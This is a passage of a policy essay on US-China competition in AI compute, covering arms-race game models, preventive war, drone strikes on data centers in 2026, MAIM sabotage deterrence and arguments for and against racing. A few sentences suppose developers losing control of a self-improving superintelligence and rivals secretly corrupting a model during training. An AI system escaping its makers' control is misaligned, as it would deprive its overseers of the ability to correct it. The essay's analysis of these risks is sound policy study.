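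| **Military use of civilian technology** | Rules that let private firms bid for defense work | The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from commercial firms |
| **State ownership** | Stakes in many technology firms, including small "golden shares" with special rights | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025 |
| **Power over private firms** | Party organizations inside companies and legal duties to support the state | The Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense orders first |

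The United States integrates its civilian and military sectors at least as closely as China does. Cheung considers the US system larger and more mature, and Kot notes that Chinese planners modeled military-civil fusion partly on it. In June 2025 the US Army gave reserve commissions to four technology executives, including one each from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. Kot counts executives' military backgrounds as a sign that a company is hard to separate from the armed forces.

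The two countries differ more in how the state relates to business. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after its employees protested, and the government didn't force it to continue. American companies can also sue their government and win. Chinese companies have far less room to refuse the state. But American AI companies have since become much more willing to do military work, so an observer in Beijing can't rely on their reluctance. Kot adds that Marxist theory denies any real separation between business and the state, which may make Chinese leaders doubt that American companies are independent.

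Kot's reasoning gives Beijing grounds to suspect that American companies' chips could serve the US military, just as Washington suspects that Chinese companies' chips could serve China's. Washington can act on its suspicion by withholding chips that China can't yet make in large numbers. Beijing has fewer ways to slow American AI, so it has mostly spent money on its own chip and AI industries.

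## Compute and arms-race reasoning

The United States and China are both adding compute, and each is suspicious of the other's purpose. People often call this an arms race. Companies would want data centers even if the two countries were close allies, whereas the usual reasoning about arms races assumes that weapons give a state only military power.

### A game with a civilian benefit

Suppose two security-seeking states each choose whether to build a large compute stock or hold back. This example leaves out commercial uses for now. The table shows what a state gets from each combination of choices. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

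| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **State builds** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, because building costs money and frightens the other side. The worst outcome is to hold back while the rival builds. Suppose a state's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 1 if only the rival builds. If the rival builds with probability p, the state can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p from holding back and 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p from building. Holding back is better when p is below one half, so the two states don't need much trust to avoid building.

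Now suppose that building also brings a civilian benefit, b, from uses such as medical research and online shopping. A state gets this benefit whatever its rival does, so building is worth 3 − p + b. Holding back is then better only when:

p < (1 − b)/2

If b is 0.4, the threshold falls to 30%. A state that thinks its rival has a 35% chance of building would have held back without the civilian benefit, but now it builds. Its rival sees the construction and builds too, although neither has become more hostile.

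At b = 1 the threshold is zero, and building is always at least as good as holding back. If b is between 1 and 2, both states build even though both would be better off if neither did. If b is above 2, both states are better off when both build than when neither does, so a treaty against data centers would fail even between states that trusted each other completely. For large commercial data centers, b is probably above 2, since companies pay for them expecting a profit.

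An expansionist state might get 5 instead of 3 from building alone, and would then build regardless of what it expected its rival to do. Without a civilian benefit, a large stock would be evidence of expansionist aims, because a security-seeking state that trusted its rival would have held back. Once the civilian benefit b passes 1, both kinds of state build, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The official in Washington then learns almost nothing about China's aims from the stock, but it still adds to China's latent capability, so she has more to fear if those aims are bad.

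The game treats building as a single decision, but a real stock of compute grows chip by chip, and each extra chip is probably worth less to the economy than the last. Commercial motives would not easily explain why a state kept building long after its companies had run out of uses for the chips. But the official could notice this only if they knew how much compute the Chinese economy could profitably use.

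### Whether the build-up is an arms race

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fear. Researchers since then have usually looked for abnormally fast military growth and for reciprocity, meaning that each side is reacting to the other. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) count a rivalry as an arms race if both states increase their military spending or troop numbers by at least 8% a year for three years in a row.

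The United States and China haven't met that standard recently. China's official defense budget grew 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the US budget grew only about 3% in 2024. AI chip sales grow about 2.5-fold each year, far above any threshold, but most of the buyers are companies.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and that military spending on it was too small to count as an arms race. The Pentagon was then spending less than 1% of its budget on AI. Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, because armed forces that fear falling behind may deploy AI systems before testing them properly.

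Reciprocity is harder to check. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described it with a simple equation for each state:

change in its arms = k × (rival's arms) − a × (its own arms) + g

Here k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a measures how much the cost of its existing arms restrains it, and g covers its reasons for arming that don't depend on the rival's stock. For compute, g would include commercial demand, which could easily be larger than everything else. Even if k were zero for both countries, their stocks would rise together, and a chart of them would look just like an arms race.

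Export controls have held down China's stock of compute since 2022, which provides a rough test. If American companies had been building mainly in reaction to that stock, they should have slowed down. Instead, the five largest owners, all American, increased their share of the world's compute between early 2024 and the end of 2025. This suggests that k is small for them, although they may have been reacting to what they expected China to build later.

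There is also little sign that China's government sees itself as racing toward superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say China isn't obviously talking or behaving that way in public, and they don't see the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors are technology companies that would benefit if a government felt it had to hurry. But public behavior is weak evidence about whether China has a secret project.

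The main reply to Scharre is that states can race by building up the inputs to military power. If a government can take over private computing in an emergency, it doesn't need to put the chips in its defense budget. Railways were a similar input before 1914. In *War by Timetable?* (1999), the historian David Stevenson describes a "railway race" in which the European powers built lines to get their armies to the front faster. France lent Russia money on the condition that it build such lines. Anyone who looked only at army size would have missed much of the competition.

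Those governments chose many of their railway routes for military reasons, and a general could say how many trains a day each line would carry to the border. Nobody can yet give a similar figure for a data center. The current build-up is probably better described as a commercial race with military consequences than as an arms race. It could still lead to conflict, because states can go to war over a shift in the balance of power even if neither planned it.

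### Fear of a coming shift in power

If a state expects to be much weaker than its rival in a few years, it may prefer to fight now. James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. One would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, and its losses from fighting would be 10, so fighting now is worth 50 to it. If it waits and its chance falls to 40%, fighting will be worth only 30, and its stronger rival will have no reason to concede more than about 30. The rival could promise today to leave it 50, but nobody could make the rival keep that promise.

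German leaders reasoned this way about Russia. In 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany might not be able to cope afterwards. He was worried partly by Russia's railways.

There were similar proposals in the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country.

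The losses from war are the main reason to doubt that compute would lead to a preventive attack. If the weakening state's losses from war are 70 instead of 10, fighting now is worth −10 and waiting is better. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like a harmless activity. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's program.

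They are less confident about a crisis in which one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Leaders might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan is already a possible cause of war, and fear of losing an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous because of the island's chip plants.

A state that fears a shift in power has to estimate how large the shift will be. Rendall and colleagues say AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Analysts can count the chips at least roughly, but the claim is right about the military power the chips will produce. Two governments could look at the same new data center and disagree about who would win a war in 2030. If both expected to win, neither would have much reason to compromise.

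### Dependence makes a target

Jacquelyn Schneider describes another route to conflict in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019). When armed forces become more effective by relying on a resource, they also give the enemy a reason to attack it. If the resource is easy to disrupt, each side has an incentive to strike first, before it loses its own supply. Her paper concerns digital technology in general, but her argument applies well to a large data center, which puts a valuable resource in a building that can't move.

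Commercial data centers have already come under attack in two wars. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Six months later, Amazon said it had been unable to restore access to the data in two of the three centers.

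Iranian state media said Iran had targeted Amazon's data center in Bahrain because it supported the US military, according to Torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the military didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. The visible effects were on banks, payments and food delivery.

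In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck five commercial data centers in Russia. Three belonged to the internet company Yandex, one to the bank Sberbank, and one served the social network VKontakte. The strikes came soon after Russian attacks on data centers in Ukraine, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. The first Yandex site, in Sasovo, reportedly houses two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

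Most experts expect repairs to the Russian data centers hit by Ukraine to take months or even years, and one Russian activist said the attacks set his country "far behind in the AI race" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026)). The extent of the damage is uncertain because the companies have said little about it. Russia's AI industry was struggling to get chips and electricity before the strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), so the strikes did not cause all its difficulties.

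The attacks support Schneider's claim that dependence creates a target. They show that drones can put a large data center out of action for a long time, and that Russia's nuclear weapons didn't deter Ukraine from trying. But Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years, so it had much less to lose from escalation than China or the United States would have in peacetime. And because both wars were already under way, the attacks don't show that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI program.

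UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*, which summarizes Politico's reporting, says the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. It also quotes the legal scholar Kubo Mačák, who explains that a data center counts as a military target only if it effectively contributes to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI might qualify. An attacker needs only a data center's location to strike it, but a commander who wants to follow this rule must also find out who is using the chips, which is the same problem the official in Washington faces.

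The strikes will also make compute harder to interpret, because companies now have a commercial reason to harden their sites. Russian businesses may already be looking to rent compute in Europe, and a count of Russia's data centers would not include it.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing what works in battle. They also say these wars can lead to bigger dangers by eroding norms. Chinese and American planners may find it easier to consider striking a commercial data center now that others have done it.

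### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the vulnerability of data centers could help keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none would try. Rivals would have a reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or its builders to lose control.

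The sabotage could start with spying and move on to secretly corrupting the model during training. If this failed, a rival could launch open cyberattacks on the data center's cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a state could protect itself by building its data centers underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, while spies and hackers could still get in.

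To keep the threat of sabotage stable, they want states to agree on which actions are more serious than others, build data centers far from cities, and avoid fortifying them. They also want rivals to distinguish "destabilizing" projects from data centers that only run consumer services. The threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections for this purpose. They suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect sites and report only whether each one complies, so that no human inspector learns any secrets.

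A rival needs to know whether a data center is training a dangerously capable model, whoever the customer is. That is somewhat easier to determine than whether the data center is civilian or military, and patterns of power use may help distinguish training from answering users' questions. But the companies that run the most popular consumer services also train the most capable models, often with the same chips. A rival that saw a large training run might not be able to tell whether it would produce a better chatbot or a model the rival couldn't tolerate.

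Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a state has 50 large data centers, one of which houses a destabilizing project. Its rival recognizes such a project 90% of the time, but also wrongly suspects each ordinary site 10% of the time. The rival would suspect 0.9 + 4.9 = 5.8 sites on average, about five of them ordinary. If it attacked the sites it suspected, most of its targets would be harmless data centers.

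Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close to superintelligence, or that sabotage would delay it for long. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress happens mostly out of sight. David Abecassis (2025) argues in *Refining MAIM* that rivals might not have time to notice and respond if they waited until AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would prefer an earlier limit, but that would probably also affect more ordinary AI development.

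Secrecy is another problem with sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer who mistakes sabotage for a software bug will try again. The attack might delay the project without the developer's government learning that its rival was watching.

If compute is as hard to interpret as the evidence suggests, MAIM could fail in two ways. A rival could miss a project it meant to stop, or it could attack a commercial data center and start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

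### Whether to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he thinks the United States must get it before China does. He also argues that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the extra time to make the system safe.

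To use a lead this way, the United States would have to know how large the lead is. But ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute could be wrong by a factor of ten, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth in chip sales. American officials who overestimated their lead could spend more time on safety than they had, and officials who underestimated it could rush unnecessarily.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's assumption about military advantage and argues that it makes racing a very bad idea. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it was finished. A system that strong would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of the country, undermining the democracy the race was meant to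 defend.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, which they consider unlikely given the energy and construction involved. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but only if the race were so close that it left no time for safety.

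Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, like the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. They assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to building alone, 1 to mutual building and 0 to restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the probability that its rival will build is above 8/9, or about 89%. A civilian benefit of 1, which was enough to end restraint in the first game, would lower this threshold only to 78%. If racing is that dangerous, states can cooperate even when their information about each other is poor.

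But Katzke and Futerman give an example that points the other way. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, they will build it, as they would at any probability above 10% that China will. This figure differs from the 89% in the game because the outcomes are rated differently, and nobody can measure how bad each outcome would be.

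Their hopes for an agreement also depend on states being able to infer a project's purpose from its computing resources. They concede that civilian and military AI are nearly indistinguishable in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centers. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing. Size is also a poor clue when companies build enormous data centers to serve their customers. A state that relied on size might accuse an ordinary AI company of breaking an agreement, or miss a secret project that used several smaller sites.

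Rendall and colleagues think a race could hurt the United States in three ways: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the technology. They worry that talk of a race could push China into one it hasn't joined. Their advice depends less on reading compute correctly than the others' does. They want governments to do more AI safety research and share the results even with rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing safety research would make sense whether or not China is racing. It might not help if China already had the lead and used it to dominate others.

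They also give a reason to worry about too much transparency. If a preventive attack is most likely when a state can see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, better monitoring could provoke one, even if inspections are reassuring most of the time.

*The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how widely experts disagree about the AI race. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people) could make relations between states more stable by removing uncertainty. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that unrestrained competition invites disaster.

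Kreps's argument is strongest if advanced AI turns out to be easier to assess than today's chips and models. States might then stop preparing for dangers that weren't real. But a state that learned it was about to fall far behind would still be alarmed. Models have also become harder to classify so far as they have grown more general. If that continues, faster development would leave officials with less time to understand each new system.

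States have more room for error if Fearon is right in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the collection. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive, because even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect submarines and missiles. New weapons would also still require design, production and training. On this view, a state that underestimated its rival's compute by half would be at a disadvantage but not in mortal danger, because it could still retaliate against an attack.

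Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also think that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Fearon's argument could keep the peace only if leaders in Washington and Beijing believed that their nuclear forces were safe from the other side's AI. If they believe him and he is wrong, they might react to a dangerous build-up too late.
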